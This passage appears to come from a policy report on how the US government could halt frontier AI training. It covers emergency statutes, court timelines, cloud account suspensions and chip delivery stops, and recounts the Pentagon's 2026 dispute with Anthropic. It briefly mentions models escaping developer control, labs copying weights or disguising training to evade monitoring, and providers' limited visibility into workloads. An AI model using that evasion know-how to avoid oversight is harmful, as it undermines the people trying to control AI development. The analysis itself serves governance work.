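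The government would be in a stronger legal position if it used the computing itself. It could place priority orders for the chips that a lab rents and assign those chips to a national laboratory or a program that defends government networks. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost $7.2 million a day, or about $2.6 billion a year. That is about 0.2% of the House's $1.15 trillion defence bill.

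The government's need for the chips would have to be genuine, however. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a government decision because the stated reason for it was a pretext. A lab would have a similar case if the government left the chips idle after booking them, or if officials had announced that they only wanted to stop the lab. Even a genuine purchase would leave the lab free to look for chips elsewhere, so the government would have to keep buying.

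An allocation order that only withholds computing would therefore be legally risky. The Act's wording is broad enough for government lawyers to defend the order, but a judge would be troubled that no competing defence need existed. The government's argument would be stronger after an attack on critical infrastructure, when it could say that defenders needed the same chips.

### Emergency economic powers

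The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 explicitly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions. The Treasury Department uses it to cut foreign companies, banks and individuals off from the American economy. A cloud company that wilfully broke such a prohibition would face large fines, and its executives could face up to 20 years in prison. Like the Defense Production Act, the law protects companies that comply in good faith.

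The law is difficult to apply to a domestic halt because it concerns foreign threats and foreign property. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

The property requirement is less of an obstacle than it seems. Anthropic's investors include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*). Courts have also accepted broad readings of "interest". In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), a federal appeals court let the government freeze an American charity's assets because Hamas had an interest in them. The government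 could argue that a foreign shareholder has an interest in a lab's computing contracts.

Officials would find it harder to show that the threat is foreign. If they fear that an American model will escape its developer's control, the danger begins in the United States. They could point instead to foreign spies who might steal the weights, or to hostile governments that might misuse the model. Those fears would justify keeping the model away from foreigners, but not obviously stopping Americans from training it.

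In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a power to "regulate" importation did not let the president impose tariffs, which made broad readings of the law riskier. In a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the usual requirement of clear authority applies to emergency statutes too. He also treated the "lack of historical precedent" for the claimed power as a sign that it went too far.

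The ruling is less damaging to a computing ban than to a tariff, because the statute lists prohibiting transactions as one of the president's powers. But a president would struggle to find a precedent for using the statute to close down part of an American industry.

Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, shows how such an order can fail even against a foreign-owned company. He invoked the 1977 law in August 2020, and on 18 September Commerce published a list of forbidden services that included internet hosting. Judge Wendy Beetlestone suspended the list on 30 October, 13 days before the hosting ban was due to begin. She relied on the law's exception for "informational materials", such as films and news. A lab could use the exception to defend a chatbot that sends text to foreign users, but it would help much less with a training run, which need not send anything abroad.

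After Trump failed to ban TikTok by executive order, Congress passed a law in 2024 that forbade app stores and hosting companies to serve it unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Congress can therefore order hosting companies to drop a customer, at least when a foreign adversary controls that customer, but a president acting alone has much less room to do so.

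### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 explicitly lets the president close any facility for "wire communication", or hand control of it to a government department, once he has proclaimed a state or threat of war involving the United States. A separate clause lets him close radio stations in other national emergencies, but that would not help to close a data center.

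Whether a cloud facility counts depends on a definition of "wire communication" that dates from the era of the telegraph and telephone. The term covers sending signals by wire, cable or a similar connection, including facilities and services "incidental to such transmission". The fiber-optic lines into a data center fit this definition well, but the AI chips fit it badly because they mainly perform calculations and the lines exist to serve them.

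The government would have a stronger argument for inference than for training, because a server that answers millions of people over the internet somewhat resembles a telephone exchange, while a cluster that spends months adjusting a model's weights does not. If the law covers only the lines, the government could cut users off from a chatbot, but a training run could continue with data stored on site. Closing the lines would still interrupt runs spread over several sites and make it difficult for engineers elsewhere to fix faults.

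A president would also find it hard to justify proclaiming a threat of war over an accident at an American lab. Section 706 might matter if the government already expected a war and feared foreign control of AI systems, but it is close to useless for a domestic halt in peacetime.

### The constitutional limits

If no statute fits, the president could claim that the Constitution itself lets him act in an emergency. President Truman tried this on 8 April 1952, when he ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued immediately. The next day one judge refused to intervene, but another ruled against the seizure on 29 April, and the Supreme Court did the same in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on 2 June, 55 days after Truman's order.

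The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition power at the time, but the government had not used it because it considered the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Justice Robert Jackson explained in a concurring opinion why such choices matter. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised him to act, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

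The AI Kill Switch Act does not clearly cover training or companies that only rent out computing. If Congress passed the bill in that form, a lab could argue under Jackson's scheme that Congress had considered shutdown powers and chosen not to go further. The sponsors could prevent that argument by adding a clause that leaves other emergency powers unchanged.

Even a president who relies on a statute faces the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before they accept that the executive has a power of vast economic or political importance. The power to shut down training at companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would surely qualify. The government's best answer is that the Defense Production Act openly authorises it to direct the economy, so Congress plainly intended some compulsion. Rozenshtein accepts this point but thinks an order becomes harder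 to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products.

A lab could also argue that training is speech, because its staff decide what the model will and will not say. This question is unsettled. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic decisions about what people see are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. A computing limit that applies to every lab regardless of its views should be easier to defend than an order against a single lab that has criticised the president.

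Property claims are more likely to win compensation than to stop an order, and the precedents favour the government even on compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output, so a customer did not get the steel it had contracted to buy. The Supreme Court refused the customer compensation because the government had frustrated its contract without taking it over. A lab whose cloud provider received an allocation order would be in much the same position.

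The owners of the closed gold mines lost too. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court found that the government had not taken the mines, because it neither occupied nor used them.

### How quickly a judge can act

Rozenshtein expects that a company facing an order under the Defense Production Act would comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days, and it normally lasts up to two weeks. The judge then decides whether to suspend the government's action for the rest of the case.

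That second decision often takes longer. The steel companies waited three weeks for it, and TikTok's users waited six weeks after Commerce published its list. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that the Pentagon put on a list of military companies in January 2021, waited eight weeks for a court to suspend the listing.

A supplier could switch off a lab's account well before any of these rulings, so the legal fight would mostly determine how long the computing stayed off. A month would be long enough to inspect a dangerous model or install new safeguards, but much too short for a halt meant to last for years.

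The lab would have to show that it would suffer serious harm while it waited for a ruling, and the government would reply that the danger from continued training was worse. Judges tend to defer considerably to officials on national security, especially if some of the evidence is secret, but they defer less when the officials contradict themselves in public.

### The Pentagon's attempt to isolate Anthropic

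In February 2026, the Pentagon tried to turn its own suppliers against Anthropic, an AI lab. It wanted to punish Anthropic or replace it as a military supplier, and did not ask anyone to stop training AI models. But its first announcement, taken literally, would have cut off Anthropic's access to computing.

The dispute concerned a $200 million contract. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Three days later he instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

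Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's cloud computing, do a great deal of work for the Pentagon. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out within days that Anthropic would lose the computing it needed if its cloud providers obeyed.

The law did not give the Defense Secretary power to forbid Amazon to sell computing to a private customer. Section 3252 of the military code lets him exclude a risky company from certain contracts and tell a contractor not to use that company as a subcontractor on sensitive systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 allows similar exclusions and can extend to other agencies. Both laws cover only what the government buys, directly or through contractors.

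The written order of 3 March was much narrower than the announcement. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Amazon could keep renting chips to Anthropic and was still doing so in June.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation under section 3252 on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. For the next several months, only the designation under the 2018 Act was in effect.

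The final rulings went the same way. On 27 August, six months after the announcement, Lin permanently set aside the section 3252 designation. That section defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that a company openly enforcing its contract did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

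The Washington court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, 206 days after the written order. The 2018 Act refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the decision, but the designation remains in force.

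The September ruling gives a future government a stronger threat against an AI company, because officials no longer have to show hostile intent under the 2018 Act. But an exclusion reduces a lab's income from government work without taking away its chips, and Anthropic released two new frontier models while the designation was in force.

A government could make the threat more effective by refusing to buy from any cloud company that serves a lab under a halt. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to weigh one customer against all their federal business. Endrias and Rozenshtein describe the closest precedent, a 2018 law that bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms maker, as a substantial part of any system. Congress passed that ban, and it would almost certainly have to pass a similar one to cover companies that rent computing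 to an American lab.

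## Cutting off rented computing in the United States

A cloud provider can stop a customer's chips within minutes, so it could act faster than any other supplier in a domestic halt. But this only works on labs that rent their computing, and no US rule clearly requires a provider to cut off an American lab. The Commerce Department has written rules for cloud companies, including a broad one in November 2026, but they concern foreign customers.

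### Who rents and who owns

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years. OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave, a smaller company that specialises in AI chips, and from Amazon, under a $38 billion contract that the two companies enlarged by $100 billion in February 2026.

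Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google. It agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's own AI chips, and in April 2026 it promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to five gigawatts of computing. It also rents from Microsoft.

These commitments run for years, and some are for unbuilt data centers, so they overstate how much computing a government could switch off today. But they suggest that an order would have to cover at least four companies for OpenAI and three for Anthropic. The government would also have to choose the right company at each site. At OpenAI's large site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings and Oracle runs the servers, so Oracle is the company that can suspend OpenAI without disrupting anyone else.

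Google, Meta and xAI mostly train in their own data centers. Ordering Google's cloud business to cut off Google DeepMind would therefore mean ordering the lab's owner directly. Heim and colleagues want rules for cloud providers to cover companies that supply computing to themselves, so that a lab cannot escape the rules by calling its use internal. Officials would then get the same records they would get from an independent provider, but the lab's own managers would still decide whether to obey. Meta also rents some computing, including $14.2 billion worth from CoreWeave under a September 2025 contract, and losing it would slow Meta down but not stop it.

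The providers also have a lot to lose. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI in late 2025, Amazon agreed in 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the $625 billion in future revenue it had under contract with commercial customers. Oracle and CoreWeave have borrowed heavily to build for a few AI customers and could find a long halt harder to survive than Microsoft would. They might well join a lab in challenging the order.

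However, cloud providers do not always protect the AI companies they invest in. Amazon reported Fable's weakness to the government in June, while it was a major investor in Anthropic.

### How a cut-off works

Cloud contracts already allow sudden suspension. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. Amazon can also end the contract to comply with the law or a government request. Google's standard terms allow immediate suspension when Google reasonably believes the law requires it.

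The big labs negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret and may contain longer notice periods. A valid order would override these contracts. Chavez (2026) explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that a US sanctions order overrides any conflicting contract, even if the provider has promised foreign customers that it will fight suspension.

The provider would first have to find all of the lab's accounts, since a large customer may have hundreds. It would then disable logins and the digital keys that programs use to reach the cloud. This would lock out the lab's engineers, but servers already running may carry on, so the provider would also have to stop them or disconnect them from one another.

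A training run would fail almost at once, because its chips depend on one another's results. The lab would lose the work done since the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the other data needed to resume training. This loss would be small, because large runs break down often and are set up to recover. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, and the chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

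The checkpoints and finished weights stay in the provider's storage, where the lab can't reach them during the suspension. If the lab holds the encryption keys, the provider may not be able to read them either. The suspension doesn't affect copies the lab keeps elsewhere, so it cuts off the lab's computing without securing the model.

Data can also disappear by accident. When a cloud server shuts down, the data on its built-in disks is often lost, which may include the newest checkpoint. Amazon normally keeps a former customer's data for 30 days, but its standard terms do not guarantee this when it ends a contract for cause or at the government's request. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the cloud systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Restoring service took about two weeks, with the help of backups at another provider. An order should therefore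 require the provider to preserve the lab's data and activity records before shutting anything down.

The provider must also decide what to do with the idle chips. Large labs usually reserve whole clusters, and the provider earns nothing from them during a suspension unless the contract requires the lab to keep paying. The provider could rent the chips to other customers, but then it could not quickly return them to the lab, and the most eager bidder might be another frontier lab. A government that wants a short halt would do better to keep the cluster reserved and settle in advance who pays for it.

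### What a provider can see

A provider can suspend a whole account without knowing what the customer is doing, but it needs to know this to stop only the customer's training. Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as record keepers, verifiers, enforcers, and securers, who protect data centers and the models inside them from theft.

Providers already do much of the record keeping for their own purposes. They know which chips a customer has rented and for how long because they bill for them, and the customer would find these records very difficult to falsify. They also measure power use and the traffic between servers to keep the equipment working, and some record how busy each chip is. But they normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data.

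Providers can use the billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have used, by multiplying the chips' top speed by the time rented. Measurements from the chips give a closer estimate of actual use. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total, because a lab could start training a model with one provider and continue with another. Neither provider would see a total above the legal limit, but both would see that the customer had rented enough chips to exceed it.

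To tell training from other work, a provider can check not only internet traffic but also whether a very large number of chips stay busy at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns. Heim and colleagues think this is probably good enough to recognise large-scale inference and the first, longest phase of training. They are more cautious about the research that reports 95 per cent accuracy, because the researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on a small range of equipment, and a 5 per cent error rate could be too high when each false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. A customer can also disguise training by changing its program, though the program would probably run more slowly.

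Providers cannot currently tell which model a customer is running without seeing the customer's code or data. They can easily carry out an order to suspend a lab's account, but they need the lab's help to stop one model and leave the others running.

Training has become harder to recognise since Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, because labs now rely more on reinforcement learning. Much of this work is inference, since the model makes many attempts at a task before the lab updates its weights. A model that practises using tools may also regularly contact other computers. A provider looking for a steady, isolated cluster could miss this kind of training.

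Labs also use more cloud providers than they used to. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, so it could see nearly all of OpenAI's computing. Today someone would have to combine records from several competing providers to get the same view. The federal government also has less information of its own because the 2023 reporting order is no longer in effect.

Confidential computing, which uses protected areas inside a chip to keep a customer's data secret from the provider, could eventually help. It could let a lab prove a specific fact about its work, such as how much computing it used, without revealing anything else. Chavez wrote in July 2026 that the technology was getting closer to meeting the need for inference but did not yet fully meet it for large-scale training. For now, a government that wants certainty has to suspend the whole cluster.

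### Commerce's rules for cloud companies

The Commerce Department has tried twice to give cloud providers a formal role in controlling who uses AI chips. In January 2024 it proposed requiring US providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, the proposal covered servers reserved for a single client as well as shared ones. It would therefore have applied to the kind of cluster that a frontier lab rents.

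The proposal would have let Commerce prohibit or restrict access to US cloud computing for certain foreign persons or for people in certain countries, as Blank Rome notes. But Commerce would have had to link them to malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later, and no power at all over risks from models developed in the United States.

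Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. By then Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting duty for AI training. The identity checks were based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so he could probably revive that part of the proposal. It would still cover only foreign customers, because the 2021 order relies on emergency economic powers that require a foreign threat.

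The second attempt took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule targets Chinese companies that rent chips in Southeast Asia because they cannot buy the best ones. Anyone who sends advanced chips abroad now needs a licence if they know that the data center will give companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, or their subsidiaries, access to computing above a threshold. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

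At 40 per cent of their rated peak, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. So a similar threshold for American customers would cover anyone who could train a prohibited model within a few weeks. Separate data centers count together if they share work, which makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting a job.

The rule also applies to chips that a data center installed years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the operator starts renting them to a restricted customer, Commerce treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. This could be a useful model for a halt, because it would let a government restrict installed chips without seizing them.

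This legal basis does not apply within the United States. Commerce can attach these conditions because the chips left the country, and a chip that goes straight from an American supplier to a data center in Texas has not been exported. The rule also depends on where the customer is based, so OpenAI could rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia without becoming a restricted customer. The provision that comes closest to covering an American lab requires a licence when someone uses the computing to train or supply models for restricted companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

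The rule works slowly even for foreign customers. Data centers that already serve restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Some press reports say they have 90 days to apply, but the law firms read it as the deadline for having the licence. One cloud executive quoted by Tom's Hardware complained that nobody knew how to apply. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify exactly which prohibition the licence would lift, or how much computing counts as "significant" for existing arrangements.

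WilmerHale also doubts that Commerce has the authority for all of this, given the department's earlier opinions on cloud computing and its support for the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. Commerce now argues that an October 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, and it has invited companies to report their own past violations. A court may have to decide whether Commerce's argument is right. The legal uncertainty would be greater if Commerce tried to extend the same statute to American labs renting computing in the United States.

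Congress would need to pass a law for a domestic halt. Heim and colleagues suggest requiring providers to refuse to supply computing above a threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval. This would suit a halt well because providers would have to refuse by default, and the government could begin the halt by withdrawing existing approvals and issuing no new ones. The law would need to say how soon a withdrawal takes effect, since a 90-day transition would let many training runs finish.

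### How quickly providers have acted

Cloud companies have cut off customers several times for their own reasons or because of foreign sanctions. None of these cases involved a frontier training run, but they give some idea of how long a provider takes to suspend a customer once it has to decide whether to do so.

Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, is the clearest example. Amazon had complained to Parler about violent posts for several weeks before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On the evening of 9 January it announced that it would suspend Parler at the end of the next day, and the site went offline on schedule. Parler sued on 11 January, but ten days later Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore service. She noted that the contract let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for a breach.

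The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft cut off the company's email and other office services on 22 July. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services on 30 July. Microsoft had acted because of European rules that did not bind India, which suggests that a cautious provider may go further than the law requires and then reverse itself when the customer sues.

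Microsoft was much slower to act against an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian and two partner publications reported on 6 August 2025 that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's data, which fits what Heim and colleagues say about the limits of what a provider can see.

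The delay gave the unit time to move the data out of Microsoft's data center, which it did within days of the first article, according to the Guardian. A lab that heard about a coming halt could copy its weights just as easily, so the government would have to keep the order secret until the provider had acted.

In all three cases the delay came from deciding what to do, and the technical work seems to have taken hours at most. A written order would leave the provider with little to decide. Stopping rented clusters in less than a day seems realistic if the government has already identified the accounts and consulted the provider's engineers. Anthropic needed under five hours to withdraw two models in June, and stopping a cluster is in some ways simpler because nobody has to sort users by nationality. Without preparation it could take several days, especially if the provider's lawyers wanted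 to check that the order was valid.

It also helps if everyone knows who ordered the cut-off. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had disconnected him. It later corrected this statement, after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose service entirely. Chavez proposes that the government always state its legal authority, so that nobody can present an official cut-off as the provider's own enforcement. In a halt, a lab that wanted to challenge the cut-off would then also know whom to sue.

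### What else would stop

Suspending a lab's account affects far fewer people than shutting down a data center. An accidental failure in Amazon's Virginia data centers on 20 October 2025 disrupted British banks, the messaging apps Snapchat and Signal, and many other services for much of a day. Suspending only Anthropic's account would not disrupt those services.

Cutting off a lab's rented computing could also disrupt service to its customers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and other companies build its models into their products. If the lab uses separate accounts or clusters for training and for serving customers, the provider can stop the training without interrupting the service. If the lab moves work freely between them, the provider would have to ask the lab which machines to leave on, and the lab could keep training on chips it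 said were serving customers.

A government could reduce the damage by phasing the order, stopping training clusters on the first day but giving hospitals and public services time to replace a model before its service ended. The Commerce Department has allowed such transitions before. When it banned the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, it let American users keep receiving updates for a limited time. It also licensed Huawei's suppliers to keep existing telephone networks running. A transition makes less sense if the model itself is the danger, because a hospital's copy is as capable as any other.

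Some models would stay available after the provider suspended the lab's account. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their own services, which may not run in that account. An order that also aims to stop people from using the models would have to name those services.

### Moving to another provider

A lab cut off by one provider would immediately look for another. Moving the model would be the easiest part of the switch. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes up about 14 terabytes at 14 bytes per number, a typical size when it includes the files for resuming training. An ordinary data-center connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about three hours.

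Finding the chips is much harder, because most capacity is already under contract and few companies have tens of thousands of connected AI chips free at short notice. The lab's software must also work on the new chips. Anthropic has an advantage because it already uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. It could postpone less urgent work and move its most important run to whichever provider the government had overlooked.

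The government would therefore have to notify all the large providers at the same time and forbid them to take on the lab as a new customer. A public order might also deter some companies that it does not name. After Amazon suspended Parler, other hosting companies turned the site away although no law barred them from serving it, and it needed five weeks to return. But a frontier lab can pay far more than Parler could, and a small provider in financial trouble might accept the risk.

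The lab could also rent computing abroad. An order to Amazon could cover its foreign data centers, since the company is American, but a foreign provider with no US business would have little reason to obey. Heim and colleagues regard international adoption as essential for this reason.

The November rule makes leaving slightly easier, because it formally abolished an export control on model weights that Commerce had never enforced. Commerce could still write to an individual lab and require it to get a licence before sending its weights abroad. Commerce would have to send that letter before suspending the lab's accounts, or on the same day at the latest, because copying the weights takes only hours.

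## Stopping chip deliveries in the United States

A delivery stop would keep new AI chips out of American data centers, but chips already installed would keep running. Suppliers probably wouldn't delay a halt for long, since Nvidia halted shipments within two weeks of new government restrictions in 2025 and 2026. The installed chips are a bigger problem than supplier delay, because if deliveries ended tomorrow, the United States would probably have about as much AI computing in two years as it has now.

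### From the foundry to the rack

A handful of American companies design most of the chips on which US labs train. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs to other companies, while Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers. Google relies on Broadcom, another American company, to turn its designs into finished chips. According to *AI chips*, a collection of estimates from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. An order that named only Nvidia would therefore leave out a large supply of chips.

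TSMC manufactures the processors for all four designers. The next step, called packaging, joins each processor to stacks of very fast memory. TSMC does much of the packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory, rather than the processors, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. A shortage of either would therefore reduce output quickly.

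Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro do much of their assembly outside the United States. Taiwan supplied 36 per cent of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5 per cent, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. China's share was 2 per cent. Once a server arrives, the data center still has to install it and connect it to power, cooling and the other machines.

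### Where an order could stop a delivery

The chip designer is the most convenient place to intervene. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Amazon are American companies, so the government could serve most of the necessary orders in a day. A designer can also stop deliveries that other companies make on its behalf, as Nvidia did in November 2026. The most likely legal basis for stopping a sale between two American companies is an allocation order under the Defense Production Act, although using that law to withhold goods has weaknesses.

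Orders to Google and Amazon would need different wording because both companies design chips for their own use. The government would have to forbid them to accept or install those chips. A ban on installation would also cover chips already in warehouses when the halt begins. The government would also have to issue orders to server makers, which may hold finished machines that Nvidia no longer controls.

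The United States already regulates some of what TSMC, a Taiwanese company, ships. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging companies that handle advanced chips, and the November 2026 rule on remote access tightened them. A foundry or packager anywhere in the world now needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless Commerce has recognised their designer as "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers based in Israel cannot become "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless they already have "approved" status.

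Commerce can thus interrupt a chip designer's supply at a foreign factory without sending anyone there. The rule is poorly suited to stopping deliveries to Texas, because it exists to keep chips from foreign adversaries and an ordinary shipment into the United States is not an export. But many chips go through another country first. If a processor is shipped from Taiwan to Mexico to be built into a server, export law can treat that shipment as a "reexport" that needs an American licence. In principle, Commerce could refuse the licence and keep the server from being built in Mexico, though this is an inference from how the rules work. Nvidia could respond by assembling more servers in the United States, so the tactic might delay deliveries for a few months but would not end them.

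The government would also find it hard to stop deliveries only to labs that rent their computing, because the chips usually belong to another company. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. When Amazon receives a shipment, it can use the chips for Anthropic, a hospital or its own shopping site. The government would have to stop the whole shipment or allow it on condition that no frontier lab uses the chips. Enforcing that condition would require the same monitoring of cloud customers as an order to suspend the labs' accounts.

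### Chips at the border

Export law offers little help with chips that stay in the country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that under the November rule even a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects Commerce to clarify the matter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports them.

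Import law looks more promising because so many servers come from abroad. No president has used it to restrict AI development, so how it would apply to a halt must be inferred from the statutes and older cases.

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust" imports that the Commerce Department finds to threaten national security. Presidents mostly use it for tariffs, but Jimmy Carter used it to ban Iranian oil in 1979 and Ronald Reagan used it to ban Libyan oil in 1982. In January 2026, Trump used it to raise tariffs on semiconductors that meet the same performance thresholds as the US export rule for China (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Customs officers therefore have a working definition of an advanced AI chip, which an import ban could reuse.

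A new investigation under Section 232 can take 270 days, but a president can probably tighten an existing measure much faster. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld Trump's decision to double the tariff on Turkish steel, even though he made it after the statute's deadlines had passed.

The government would have more trouble explaining why the imports are the threat. Section 232 mainly addresses the damage that foreign supply can do to industries needed for national defence. In a halt, the danger would come from what American labs do with the chips, and identical chips made in Arizona would be just as dangerous. Government lawyers could reply that the statute lets the president consider other relevant factors and that courts rarely second-guess him on national security. Those arguments might keep a ban in place for some months, though that is far from certain.

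The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 explicitly covers imports of foreign-owned property, but it applies only when there is a foreign threat. Nvidia could also try to buy the chips outright before they reach the border and argue that no foreigner still has an interest in them.

Commerce has mentioned import restrictions as a possible response to countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA. Such a restriction would be meant to pressure a foreign government, but it might also reduce American supply, especially if the country assembled many servers for the US market.

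Domestic production will gradually weaken a border stop. TSMC began making processors for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Export law applies to these processors when they leave the United States, and import law applies when they return. TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, plan packaging plants in Arizona that would make the trip unnecessary. Even then, a ban on imported memory could hold up production until American factories made enough of it. A border stop could probably block most new AI computing for the next year or two, but a government should not count on it still working in the 2030s.

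### How fast suppliers have stopped

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for China to comply with earlier US export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia announced this the next day and expected to lose $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The loss came from stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had already promised to buy. Nvidia later put the charge at $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials.

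The H20 letter shows that a supplier can stop deliveries quickly when the government names one product and one destination. Nvidia only had to stop exporting the chip, without investigating its customers or changing the product, and the threat of criminal penalties gave it a good reason to act at once. The government reversed its decision about as easily, telling Nvidia in July 2025 that it would grant licences.

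But the letter had no effect on H20s already in China, which could still be used for training. A group quoted by Fidelity wrote that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had installed some of them in a facility used to train a large model.

Nvidia's halt to deliveries in November 2026 was broader and less orderly. Commerce released its remote-access rule on 16 November. The following week the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was blocking server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, so Nvidia acted within 13 days of the rule's release. The server makers had to tell their customers that the orders would not arrive.

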